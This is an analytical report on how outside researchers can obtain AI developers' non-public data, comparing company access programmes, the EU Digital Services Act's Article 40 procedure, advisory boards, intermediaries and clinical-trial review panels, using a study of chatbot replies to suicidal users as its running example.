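# Independent review of researchers' requests for AI developers' data: merit, public interest and priority

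## What researchers ask AI developers for, and who decides today

AI developers are the companies that build and run AI models, such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Each holds a great deal of non-public information, called *developer data*, including its users' conversations, the text used to train its models and the results of its own safety tests. Researchers, including psychiatrists and economists, ask for this data to study how AI affects the people who use it. For now, the developer mostly decides who gets it. The alternative is an *access body*, an organisation separate from the developer that reviews researchers' requests. Medicine and official statistics have had such review panels for years, and from January 2027 a national regulator will be able to approve some requests for ChatGPT data under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

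### A study that outsiders cannot do alone

A psychiatrist might want to know how often people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts refuse its advice to call a crisis line, what the chatbot does next, and whether those who refuse ever get help.

Researchers can study some chatbot behavior without developers' data. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. In each conversation, the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, gave a stock refusal to every recommendation of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject. All the chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. They differed in how long they continued after being refused. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average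 of 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In all five product lines where the team could compare two consecutive versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

The team needed no company's permission for any of this. But its simulated user had no age, history or circumstances and refused in the same stock words every time, whereas real people soften their refusals, explain them or change their minds. The team also reached the models through an API, which gives software direct access to a model, and the consumer apps may add instructions and safety layers that change how the model behaves. So the audit doesn't establish how the apps behave with real people, how many of them refuse, or whether a persistent chatbot does them any good.

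Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimated how many conversations there were in which a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them, or failed to discourage them. They found no public source with complete data, so they combined several figures. The main one came from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports that around 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that percentage to their estimate of all US chatbot users, then applied a failure rate derived from OpenAI's grading of its own models. They estimated that there were about 2.4 million conversations with such a failure in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

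They rate their confidence in this as medium, which seems generous. They apply OpenAI's percentage to the whole industry, although OpenAI's share of users had fallen to about 60% by the end of 2025 and Google had published no equivalent figure for Gemini as of May 2026. They also use the same 0.15% for every month of both years, so the estimated threefold rise in conversations about self-harm reflects only the rise in the number of users. The method could not detect whether people were confiding in chatbots more often than before.

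Some researchers ask users for their logs instead. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. These real conversations, some thousands of messages long, show how a delusion can build up over time. The sample cannot be used to estimate how common this is, because everyone in it came forward because of harm and the team left out logs without signs of delusion. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of adverse events with independent researchers.

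Public collections of volunteered chats, such as the WildChat dataset, have a similar weakness. The Center for Humane Technology, a US advocacy group, points out that people who are eager to publish their chats may be unlike everybody else, and that many of the chats in WildChat are with obsolete models. It also describes the case of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. Parts of his conversations became public only because his family sued. (The Center advised the family's lawyers, so it has a side in the matter.)

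### The kinds of developer data

Chat logs would show the psychiatrist how often people refuse help, but not why newer versions stopped recommending it sooner. Nepal and colleagues write that their own data cannot show this either. Other kinds of developer data probably contain the explanation.

| Kind | What it contains | What it could tell the psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data | Records of how people use the product, chiefly chat logs and their metadata (time, length, model version) | How often real users refuse help, what the chatbot does then, whether they come back |
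| Training data | The text, examples and human ratings from which the model learned | Whether the ratings rewarded replies that dropped the subject |
| Internal evaluations and design documents | The company's own test results, its rules for model behaviour, records of product decisions | Whether the company knew that the newer version stopped sooner, and whether it intended this |
| Model internals | The model's learned parameters and the activity inside it as it writes a reply | Whether the model still represents the user as being at risk after it has stopped recommending help |

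Usage data varies widely in detail. The Center for Humane Technology wants transcripts at a minimum, and preferably all of an anonymised user's sessions over time, since some of the patterns in the Raine case appeared only across sessions. Companies, which have users' privacy to protect, instead offer outsiders counts and category labels for large samples.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to a model's inputs and outputs from access to its internal workings. An ordinary API account gives only the first kind, so a researcher can use it to find out that a model stops recommending help, but not what happens inside the model when it does. Internal test results and design documents are even harder to get, though embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with some of an employee's access, may see some of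 them.

### What the company programmes grant

Most of what companies call researcher access is free or cheap use of their products. The OpenAI Researcher Access Program offers researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for twelve months, for any publicly available model. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, reviewers consider whether a proposal is relevant and fits the programme's objectives and research priorities, and they check that the applicant and institution are genuine.

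Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program is about the same size, offering $1,000 in credits for work on AI safety and alignment topics "we consider high priority" (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026). Staff evaluate submissions once a month. Anthropic may reject an application for any reason and does not explain rejections, saying that it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. The programme gives no access to non-public models. The rules for the separate AI for Science credits let Anthropic choose the winner "in its sole discretion".

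In the summer of 2026, both companies added subscriptions, or seats, for researchers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reported that OpenAI's first intake was 10,000 users. In August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted seats for one year.

All of these offers lower the price of something researchers can already buy. Anthropic tells applicants who cannot wait for the monthly review to buy credits in the meantime. Credits worth $1,000 would help a researcher repeat the scripted audit, but no amount would give the psychiatrist access to a real conversation. Credits also leave control with the company, because it can withdraw them. For this reason, Adan and colleagues, who score how far evaluators control the resources they depend on, count a provider's credits as only partly the evaluator's own, while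 they count a philanthropic grant as fully the evaluator's own.

The best survey of these schemes is *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026), by a chemist at Yeshiva University. Lavinda gathered 15 publicly documented pathways by which academics and non-profits can get access to advanced AI, and saved their public pages on 19 September 2026. Ten met her inclusion rules. AI companies run six, a US public agency runs one, and universities or a consortium run three. Six award credits, two award seats, one awards computing time and one awards a mixture. She then had the saved pages coded against a ten-item codebook in two model-assisted passes, each made without access to the other's answers.

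Nine of the ten programmes stated who was eligible, and both coding passes agreed on that. Six did not say how long access lasts. Seven reported either no measure of use or outcomes or only a count of the awards they had made. In Lavinda's coding sheets, the three that scored on outcomes were the University of Toronto's, a Connecticut consortium's and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers. Lavinda notes that OpenAI's score is based on general figures for ChatGPT use in science, so none of the six company programmes had a public measure of what its own recipients did with their awards. This leaves both the companies and their critics without published evidence on whether the selection process picks productive projects.

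Her other results are less certain. Eight or nine programmes, depending on the pass, did not set out a clear way for researchers to use an award without a further step by their university, but on this question the two passes agreed for only five of the ten programmes. Lavinda illustrates the problem with a single case, her own award of a 25-seat workspace. University policy required her to consult the IT department, and 18 days after her request she had a ticket number but no answer. The survey also cannot show how rare data grants are, because it included only programmes that offered models, an API or computing power.

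### Two programmes that do share data

In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) invited proposals for its Economic Research Exchange. Each selected project gets $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. The call lists seven criteria, including relevance to the in-house economics team's priority questions, methodological rigour, feasibility, and the potential to add credible outside evidence. OpenAI gives preference to researchers who have published in the area or who bring unique data. Selected researchers keep control of design and analysis, but they must coordinate publication through an agreed OpenAI review path. OpenAI will not share conversation data "under any circumstances". The OpenAI page lists 14 projects in the first cohort.

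Our psychiatrist would have a hard time here because the ten priority questions are all economic. The closest one is about household welfare and mentions how people navigate health decisions. OpenAI says the list is not exhaustive, but even a successful applicant would not see any transcripts.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in spring 2026 in which three outside groups designed their own studies. The groups were a lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Each group wrote a set of questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received the resulting categories and counts but not the conversations. Anthropic's contracts limited its right of review to user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information,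 and accuracy. The groups are free to publish findings that embarrass the company.

Anthropic selected research groups informally. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), it chose groups that had expertise it lacked and that it already had a relationship with. Its Societal Impacts team had the final say on what data to share, and it redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories in each study. It also withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading categories.

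The psychiatrist could use this tool to have Claude check each conversation for a disclosure, a refusal and a further recommendation of help, and the results would describe real users of the real app. But the researchers cannot read the conversations to catch Claude's mistakes, and each study draws a new random sample, so nobody can follow one person over weeks. There might also be few relevant conversations. If OpenAI's 0.15% carried over to Claude conversations (a loose comparison, since it is a weekly share of ChatGPT users), a sample of 250,000 would contain fewer than 400 relevant ones, and the tool drops any category below a minimum size. Anthropic has since opened a form for other interested researchers, but warned that the pilot was slow and expensive to run.

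### Whether companies favour research that suits them

Harrington and Vermeulen's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined six developers using documents and interviews with researchers. It concluded that developers act as gatekeepers, so they can give preference to research that matches their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. It found the selection processes somewhat unclear. No leading developer gave access to training data, for legal, reputational and competitive reasons, and none shared information about usage trends.

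The point about usage is now out of date, as OpenAI's self-harm figures and the Anthropic pilot show. The point about training data still holds, because none of the company programmes described above offers that data. The companies write their priorities into the criteria. OpenAI assesses applications for credits against its research priorities and Exchange proposals against its economics team's questions, and Anthropic reserves its safety credits for topics it ranks highly.

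That doesn't prove that companies screen out awkward research. OpenAI's list of interests for its credits includes the misuse of its API and the fairness of its models, both unflattering subjects, and Anthropic promised its pilot partners in writing that they could publish inconvenient results. A company may also spend its own credits as it likes. The argument is much stronger for data, because a researcher whom OpenAI turns down cannot buy ChatGPT logs elsewhere. Settling the matter would take a record of refused proposals and the reasons for each decision. Anthropic gives unsuccessful applicants for credits no reasons, and OpenAI's page on the Exchange shows only the winners.

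The Center for Humane Technology also worries that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering findings. Anthropic's contracts protect publication, but they cannot guarantee that the company will invite the same group back.

### Eligibility, merit and priority

The companies' criteria mix three questions that any fair review has to keep separate. Eligibility is about who may apply, for example whether the applicant has a research affiliation or lives in a country the programme serves. A project has merit if its method could answer the question and its team could carry it out. Priority is about which of those projects goes first, and it arises only when there are more of them than places.

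OpenAI's FAQ says its credit programme tests eligibility (affiliation, genuineness) and priority (fit with the company's agenda), but mentions no test of method. The Exchange does test method, but it lists rigour alongside relevance to the in-house team without weighting the criteria. Of the three tests, eligibility is the easiest to write down and gives the least information about the research; nine of Lavinda's ten programmes spelled it out.

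The psychiatrist's next step after a refusal depends on the reason for it. An ineligible applicant needs a partner at a university, a weak design needs more work, and a sound study that lost out on priority needs another round or a larger programme. Separating merit from priority also matters when applicants suspect favouritism. If reviewers settle merit before anyone considers priority, there is at least a record that a study was sound when it is rejected because its subject is unwelcome.

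Reviewers can apply any of these tests as a gate or a score. A *gate* is a condition that a request must meet whatever its other strengths, such as OpenAI's rule that no Exchange project gets conversation data. A *score* is a grade that reviewers can weigh against others, so an urgent question might make up for a slightly weaker method.

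## Who could decide instead: boards, regulators and intermediaries

People who think AI developers should not be the only judges of these requests have proposed three kinds of access body. An advisory board reviews a request and makes a recommendation, but the developer still decides. A regulator can order a company to hand over data. An intermediary between researchers and companies vets the researchers and sometimes looks after the data, and whether it can overrule a company depends on the law or contract behind it. The EU has put regulators in charge of requests to the largest online services, but as of mid-September 2026 they had not approved any.

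### Advisory boards

The best-known proposal for a board comes from Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (2022). A foundation model is a large general-purpose model such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Under the proposal, a developer publishes a call that lists the models on offer and the risks it considers most serious. Researchers apply by stating their study's goals, the kind of access it needs and how they would manage any risks. The board reviews each application, bringing in extra reviewers if necessary, and makes a recommendation to the developer, which approves, rejects or defers the request.

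Liang and colleagues were thinking mainly of access to models, but the same form would suit a psychiatrist who wants to know what happens after people refuse a chatbot's advice to call a crisis line. The application would state the question, the chat logs needed to answer it and the steps to protect the people in them.

There are practical reasons to leave the decision with the developer. In 2022 no law required an AI company to give researchers anything, so a board could work only with companies that chose to join, and few would have joined if the board could order them to release a model. The developer also faces the lawsuits and bad publicity if a release goes wrong. But a company can ignore the board whenever it dislikes a sound proposal, and because it writes the call for proposals, it can also exclude a subject from the start. If the board published its recommendations, though, the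 public would at least see when a company rejected a good study.

Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues dealt with a narrower problem in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Testing a model for dangerous behaviour can look like misusing it, and researchers feared that companies would suspend their accounts or sue them. Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to promise not to punish research done in good faith. A company could let outside organisations, such as universities, review researchers and decide who gets that protection. Their decisions would carry more force than a recommendation, because an approved researcher's account would be safe. But the protection covers only testing a product already on sale, so our psychiatrist would still have no chat logs.

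In their 2024 study, Harrington and Vermeulen proposed a mediated programme, with an independent organisation between the applicants and the developer.

The company programmes of 2026 are very different from these arrangements because the companies' own staff still make the decisions. Anthropic promised its pilot partners that they could publish embarrassing results, but a promise like that helps only people the company has already picked.

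### One request under Article 40

Under the DSA, researchers do not need the company's agreement. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and which the European Commission has designated as very large. Under Article 40(12), researchers ask the company itself for publicly accessible data from its service, such as public posts. Under Article 40(4), they can ask for non-public data, and a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, decides whether the company must provide it.

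Suppose the psychiatrist works at a German university and wants records of ChatGPT conversations in which users disclosed suicidal thoughts and turned down a crisis line. Once the rules reach ChatGPT in January 2027, the psychiatrist could file an application on the EU's data access portal. Each application covers one company, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), the Irish regulator's answers to common questions, so a comparison with a second service would take a second application. The applicants must meet all seven conditions in Article 40(8), which the law firm behind Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reprints in full. In short, they must:

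- belong to a research organisation;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the study;
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential, and describe how they will do it;
- show that they need the data for the period requested, and that the results will help in understanding systemic risks;
- carry out the research for that purpose, meaning the study of certain harms to society in the EU (mental well-being is on the list) and of companies' measures against them;
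- promise to publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

An applicant must meet all seven conditions, so someone with no research affiliation fails however good the study is. An applicant who meets every condition has a claim to the data, because under Article 40 the coordinator "shall grant" the status. The coordinator doesn't score applications against each other.

None of the conditions directly requires the study's method to be sound. The fifth comes closest, because an applicant can hardly show that results will help in understanding a risk if the method cannot produce any. The rules also allow for other people's judgements of quality. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the detailed procedure for these requests. In its preamble, the Commission asks applicants to include the results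 of any evaluation by their funder, so the regulator would see if a research council's reviewers had already approved the psychiatrist's study.

The psychiatrist could apply to the German coordinator or directly to Coimisiún na Meán, which decides in either case because OpenAI has its EU base in Ireland. The German coordinator would make an initial assessment and forward it with the application. Coimisiún na Meán must consider that assessment but need not follow it. Most of the largest services have their EU base in Ireland, and Coimisiún na Meán expects many applications, so it encourages researchers in the EU to start with their own coordinator.

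If the application succeeds, Coimisiún na Meán sends OpenAI a *reasoned request*, a formal demand for the data that includes the start and end dates of access, a summary of the project and the conditions of access. The regulator decides whether the company transfers files to the researchers or lets them work in a secure environment from which they cannot extract anything. It also publishes an overview of the request on the portal.

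OpenAI could not refuse a request outright. It could ask the regulator to amend the request only if it did not have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, and it would have to propose an alternative. If it disagreed with the regulator's decision, it could ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator may decline to take part and is not bound by the mediator.

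| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator in the company's country | 80 working days from submission, longer if it gives reasons |
| Ask for an amendment | Company | 15 days after receiving the request |
| Decide on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days after that decision |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Coordinator and company | 20 working days |
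| Finish mediation | Mediator and parties | At most 40 working days |

A request that reached every time limit would take about 33 weeks. That excludes public holidays, lawsuits, the time the regulator gives the company to deliver the data, and any extensions of the first step, which the delegated act does not cap. An initial assessment in Germany does not add to the 80 days, because the clock starts when the researcher submits the application, but it leaves the Irish regulator less time.

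### What researchers could ask for, and what they could do with it

Researchers may request any type of data that meets the conditions, even if it is not in the catalogues that companies must publish of what they hold. The Commission's examples in the delegated act come mostly from social media (relationship networks, comments, recommendations) and do not include chat transcripts. They do include the results of a company's tests of new features before release and records of changes to its content moderation systems. These would interest the psychiatrist because they might show whether a developer knew that its newer chatbot gave up sooner.

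The psychiatrist would also have to explain why other sources would not be enough. The coordinator must check this under the delegated act, and Coimisiún na Meán tells applicants on its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* page to consider public data first. A request to study how chatbots respond to a scripted refusal would probably fail this check, because researchers have answered that question without any company's help. A request to study how many real people refuse, and what they do afterwards, would have a much stronger case.

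Coimisiún na Meán expects approved researchers to apply again if they want to reuse the data for a second study, keep access for longer or add a colleague. Researchers are not allowed to show the data to a journal's reviewers, so nobody outside the team could check the psychiatrist's analysis against the original conversations without getting access themselves. Some of these restrictions come with handling sensitive records. The rule on new colleagues seems harder to defend, because research teams often change and a replacement could wait 80 working days for a decision.

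The company may not add storage or deletion rules that would hinder the research, or restrict the use of standard analytical tools, unless the reasoned request includes those limits. It must also supply the documentation that researchers need to understand the data. The coordinator sets the conditions and can consider non-disclosure agreements and other contracts when doing so, whereas the company sets the conditions alone in its own programmes.

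A regulator must give a refused applicant its reasons, which Anthropic does not do for people it turns down for credits. The delegated act requires a public overview of every request that a coordinator issues, but not of refusals. Outsiders will therefore be able to see which studies the regulators approved but not compare them with the ones they refused.

### The optional advisory mechanism

EU legislators foresaw that regulators might need help, so Article 40(13) lets the Commission set up "independent advisory mechanisms" where necessary. The Commission's delegated act is modest. It says a coordinator "may decide to consult experts" before issuing a reasoned request or ruling on an amendment. The experts must have relevant expertise and sign a declaration that they have no financial or personal ties to the company or the applicants, and no interest in the outcome.

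This is very different from a standing review board, because the coordinator chooses whether to ask, whom to ask and what to ask about, and nobody has to follow the advice. The Commission's examples of suitable topics are the conditions of access, the wording of the request and the handling of amendments. They do not include scientific merit, although the text leaves room for it. Coordinators record each opinion in AGORA, the information system they share with the Commission, but the delegated act does not require them to publish the opinions.

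### The record by late 2026

Rules that took effect on 29 October 2025 allow researchers to request non-public data. That week AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin, applied to the German coordinator for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI-written summary.

Coimisiún na Meán had not issued a reasoned request by June 2026, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a briefing from an Irish law firm, which also mentions a report of one rejected application. Three months later, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants, said in a Hamburg keynote that coordinators go through several rounds of questions with researchers before considering approval, and that they had approved no applications so far. Her remarks are recorded in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of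 the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine*, dated 16 September. These are another academic's notes on the talk, but they are consistent with Matheson's account.

One report conflicts with this. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote on 4 September, in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, that AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted-researcher access to investigate Google. AlgorithmWatch's account describes only a request, and Weller was speaking twelve days later, so the report is probably mistaken.

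Neither Matheson nor Bruns gives the number of applications, so the one reported rejection is not enough to calculate a refusal rate. If Weller was right, AlgorithmWatch had been refused or was still waiting. The ordinary 80 working days for its request ran out around the end of February 2026, and by mid-September nearly three times that period had passed.

The first decisions will set precedents for later ones, and Matheson describes the process as hard for everyone involved, so the delay isn't fair evidence that regulators don't want to approve anything. The regulator has to deal with the researchers, their institutions, the company and perhaps experts and a mediator. It must apply copyright and data protection law as well as the DSA, and monitor the project after access begins, since it can end access if the researchers stop meeting the conditions. Matheson expected a first reasoned request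 before long. But ten months without an answer takes up much of a postdoctoral researcher's two-year contract, and people in that position may decide that applying isn't worth it.

There will probably be enough demand from researchers. In spring 2025, before the rules took effect, 116 researchers answered Coimisiún na Meán's survey about their plans and needs, and Matheson reads the survey evidence as showing strong interest.

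### ChatGPT from January 2027

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had counted 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. OpenAI has four months to comply, so from January 2027 it must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, pay for independent audits and answer data requests under Article 40. A researcher who applied in the first week of January could expect a decision by about the end of April, if the regulator kept to the 80 days.

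The other route, for public data, opens at the same time, but it will probably give researchers little data because most ChatGPT conversations are private, whereas social media companies have billions of public posts.

The DSA has no category for chatbots, and ChatGPT was designated under it because it can search the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", in a statement quoted by Business Standard. Many conversations involve no search, so it is unclear whether the DSA's duties, and the rights they give researchers, apply to ordinary chat.

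One argument for the narrow reading is that the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and a chatbot answering from what it learned in training does not do that. The narrow reading also has a precedent. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging service.

Vermeulen and Lemoine nevertheless see two ways the obligations could extend beyond ChatGPT's search function. Companies must assess risks from the design of their service and its "related systems", and the chat function may count as one. Even if it does not, they argue, the way OpenAI trains and designs its model affects the quality of the search answers, so OpenAI would still have to examine the model. Vermeulen is not neutral, as he had argued since 2023 for designating ChatGPT as a search engine. The Commission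 has also said it can investigate the functionalities behind ChatGPT and related systems where applicable.

The broader reading fits the purpose of the law better. The Commission names users' mental well-being among the risks that designated services must address, and a chatbot seems more likely to affect their well-being through long conversations than through web searches. OpenAI would still have a reasonable argument from the text for the narrower reading.

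Some studies would avoid the problem, such as one on which news sites ChatGPT cites before an election, because they examine its search function. Coverage is doubtful for most of the psychiatrist's study. ChatGPT may search the web to find a local crisis line, and there is a stronger case for covering those conversations. But a sample of only those conversations would leave out the most important cases, in which the chatbot recommended nothing.

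OpenAI probably could not raise this objection through an amendment request, because neither of the two permitted grounds covers a claim that the data falls outside the law. Matheson advises that a company that believes a researcher has no right to any data may need to challenge the reasoned request through the appeal routes in Irish broadcasting law, which have tight time limits. The regulator's decision is therefore final only if no one challenges it in court, and the first researcher to ask for ordinary ChatGPT conversations may have to wait for judges to decide what the designation covers.

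The designation also does not help people who study chatbots from companies the Commission has not designated. They still depend on the developer's goodwill, however serious the risk they want to examine. Weller noted that researchers outside the EU can use Article 40, as long as they are studying risks in the EU.

### Intermediaries

An intermediary is meant to do work that suits neither companies, which are poor judges of research that may embarrass them, nor regulators, which do not usually run data services. In 2022, a working group of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, made an influential proposal for such a body. The group, which focused on researchers' access to platform data, had drafted a code of conduct for sharing that data lawfully under EU privacy law. It wanted an intermediary independent of the platforms to check research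 proposals and their privacy safeguards before any data was shared.

The Observatory then set up another working group to plan the body. The Commission did not create such a body in the delegated act three years later, and left the vetting to the coordinators, who can consult individual experts. An intermediary could still have a role, because the delegated act allows a third party to run the secure environment in which researchers work. A body like the Observatory's could run such an environment, or supply experts to coordinators that asked for them, but under the present rules it could not decide on a request.

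Ofcom, the British communications regulator, compared the possible designs more systematically in *Researchers’ access to information from regulated services* (2025), a report to Parliament on research into online safety. The designs carry over fairly easily to AI developers, though the report was not written with them in mind. It set out three options. The government could clarify what researchers may already do, such as collecting data that users donate. It could require companies to run access schemes themselves, with a regulator to enforce the duty. Or it could give an independent intermediary legal powers to manage access, in one of three forms.

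| Model | Who approves researchers | Who holds the data | How disputes are handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company scheme with a backstop regulator | The company | The company | The company's own appeals process, with a regulator enforcing the duty |
| Direct access intermediary | The intermediary | The company | The intermediary can mediate |
| Notice to service intermediary | The intermediary | The company | The intermediary and the company assess proposals together, and the intermediary can mediate |
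| Repository intermediary | The intermediary | The intermediary, or the company behind an interface that the intermediary runs | Not specified in Ofcom's summary |

The company scheme would be the cheapest and could be fast, because companies would publish set types of data instead of preparing a dataset for each project. It would suit a researcher who wanted monthly counts of how often ChatGPT shows a crisis line, but it would be useless to one with an unusual question, since researchers would have no say in which data the company offered. The direct access intermediary would cover much the same data, but a company could no longer turn away a qualified researcher on its own.

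The psychiatrist would need the notice to service model, in which researchers can ask for specific datasets, including private and sensitive ones. This model is also the closest to the EU's Article 40, under which the coordinator decides and the company can object only on listed grounds. In Ofcom's version, the intermediary and the company "could work together to assess proposals" and offer alternatives if they turn down the original request. It is unclear from Ofcom's summary who decides if they disagree. If the company does, the intermediary has only an advisory role, with more administrative work than an advisory board.

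A repository would avoid some of these disputes, because the intermediary could grant access to data it already held. But companies would first have to deposit the data, either voluntarily or under a legal duty. Depositing chat logs might also mean copying millions of private conversations to another organisation, which would then have to protect them.

Ofcom expected no single model to meet every need and suggested combining them. It also doubted whether any existing British authority had the skills to act as the intermediary, so the country might need a new body. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already lets ministers make regulations on researchers' access to online safety information, so they can begin without a new Act of Parliament.

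### Who judges best, and who can compel

Many researchers would rather have scientists than officials assess their work, and on questions of method they have a good case. Suppose the psychiatrist asks for 200,000 conversations. Whether that is too many depends on how rare refusals are, how reliably a classifier can find them, and how large a difference between model versions the study needs to detect. Someone trained in statistics and clinical research can work this out, but a lawyer at a media regulator probably can't. Although Article 40 doesn't list scientific merit as a condition, the coordinator must still decide whether the data is necessary and proportionate, and it cannot do that without understanding the method.

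The usual reply is that scientists cannot make a company do anything. The best evidence for this is X's (formerly Twitter's) handling of requests under Article 40's other route, in which companies themselves vet researchers who ask for public data. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that X accepted only 4.7% of the requests it received. The access X did offer was no better than a subscription anyone could buy for $5,000 a month, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026). Even if a panel of professors had recommended every rejected project, the result would have been the same.

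A €120 million fine prompted X to act. The Commission imposed it in December 2025 for three breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's revised remedies, which include free access to its data interface in generous volumes and faster decisions on applications. In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) warns that the published details are thin and that X may have offered the remedies only to avoid daily penalties.

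Courts can also compel companies to give researchers data. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to public data for research ahead of the Hungarian elections. The same group had lost an earlier case because the court thought it had waited too long to sue. Suing is a realistic option for public data because researchers have a right to it that they can enforce directly against the company. For non-public data, the company's duty begins only when a coordinator issues a reasoned request, so researchers have nothing to enforce until then.

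The evidence from X shows that a large company will change its terms under legal pressure, but all of it concerns public data. Public posts are much less sensitive than conversations about suicide, so companies will have better arguments for resisting requests for those conversations. A power to compel access also helps only when the regulator uses it. In less than a year, the coordinators' route had produced fewer approvals than X's own vetting, which is a poor start even for a new system.

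The two claims are compatible, because scientists can assess the method while the regulator makes and enforces the decision. The delegated act already permits this. Coordinators could improve the process by routinely consulting experts when an application depends on a question of method, and by publishing the experts' opinions with personal and confidential details removed. Both steps would add work to a process that is already slow.

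The experts may be hard to find, because the declaration they must sign rules out financial ties to the company, and AI companies now give credits, subscriptions and grants to many researchers. If a subscription counts as a financial tie, a coordinator seeking reviewers for a ChatGPT study would have to exclude many of the people who know the product best.

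## Scientific merit and feasibility

An access body has to tell its independent experts what to judge, including the study's scientific merit and feasibility. *Scientific merit* is how likely the study's question and method are to produce reliable new knowledge. *Feasibility* is whether the team can carry out the study with existing data and the time and money available.

A study can have scientific merit but not be feasible, or the reverse. The psychiatrist might want to know whether people who refuse a chatbot's advice to call a crisis line see a doctor in the following month. That would be well worth knowing, and the design could be excellent, but the developer has no medical records, so the psychiatrist could not find the answer in its logs. A monthly count of users who type the word "sad" would be easy to produce but nearly worthless, because people also use the word about films and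 football results.

### What each review covers

| Test | What reviewers check | Example from the psychiatrist's study |
|---|---|---|
| Merit | Question | Have scripted audits already answered it? |
| Merit | Design | Can it separate the chatbot's effect from differences between the people who refuse help and those who accept it? |
| Merit | Sample | Do 200,000 conversations contain enough refusals? |
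| Merit | Analysis plan | How will the team recognise a refusal, and what will it compare? |
| Merit | Team's skills | Has anyone on the team analysed this much text before? |
| Feasibility | Existence of the data | Does the company keep logs long enough to show whether a user came back? |
| Feasibility | Extraction | Can the company find the right conversations and remove names from them at a reasonable cost? |
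| Feasibility | Team's resources | Does the university have a secure place to store the logs, and money for an analyst? |
| Feasibility | Timing | Will the results arrive while people still use this version of the chatbot? |

Reviewers consider the team under both merit and feasibility because skilled researchers may lack money or equipment, and well-resourced ones may lack skills. In *Want To Hold Tech Companies Accountable?*, Wagner (2024) argues that the real shortage is of skills, because few researchers have the mix of social science and computer science needed to analyse platform data. Her article is an opinion piece and does not estimate how many do.

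Researchers also seem to be short of resources. In Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), only 39% of respondents had access to a secure processing environment. Only 16% had full funding for the applications they planned, and another 20% had funding that was still in progress or depended on getting the data. A strict feasibility test would block some of that last group, because the funder would be waiting for the access body to approve the request while the access body waited for proof of funding. Approving the study on condition that funding is secured would solve this.

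### Panels for clinical trial data

Medical researchers have more than a decade's experience of this kind of review. Drug companies collect a record for each participant in their trials, and outside researchers may request those records to check a company's conclusions or to study new questions. Three organisations that handle these requests publish figures on the outcomes.

The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project has shared Johnson & Johnson's trial data since 2014. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) describes its review process. Several of YODA's clinical researchers read each request without seeing who the applicant or funder is. They check that the purpose is clear, that the work would add to general scientific or medical knowledge, and that the data can answer the question. The company,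 which also does not see the applicant's name, checks whether it has the right variables and how much work it would take to prepare them. YODA makes the final decision. When its team cannot verify a proposal's merit, it brings in outside reviewers, according to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*.

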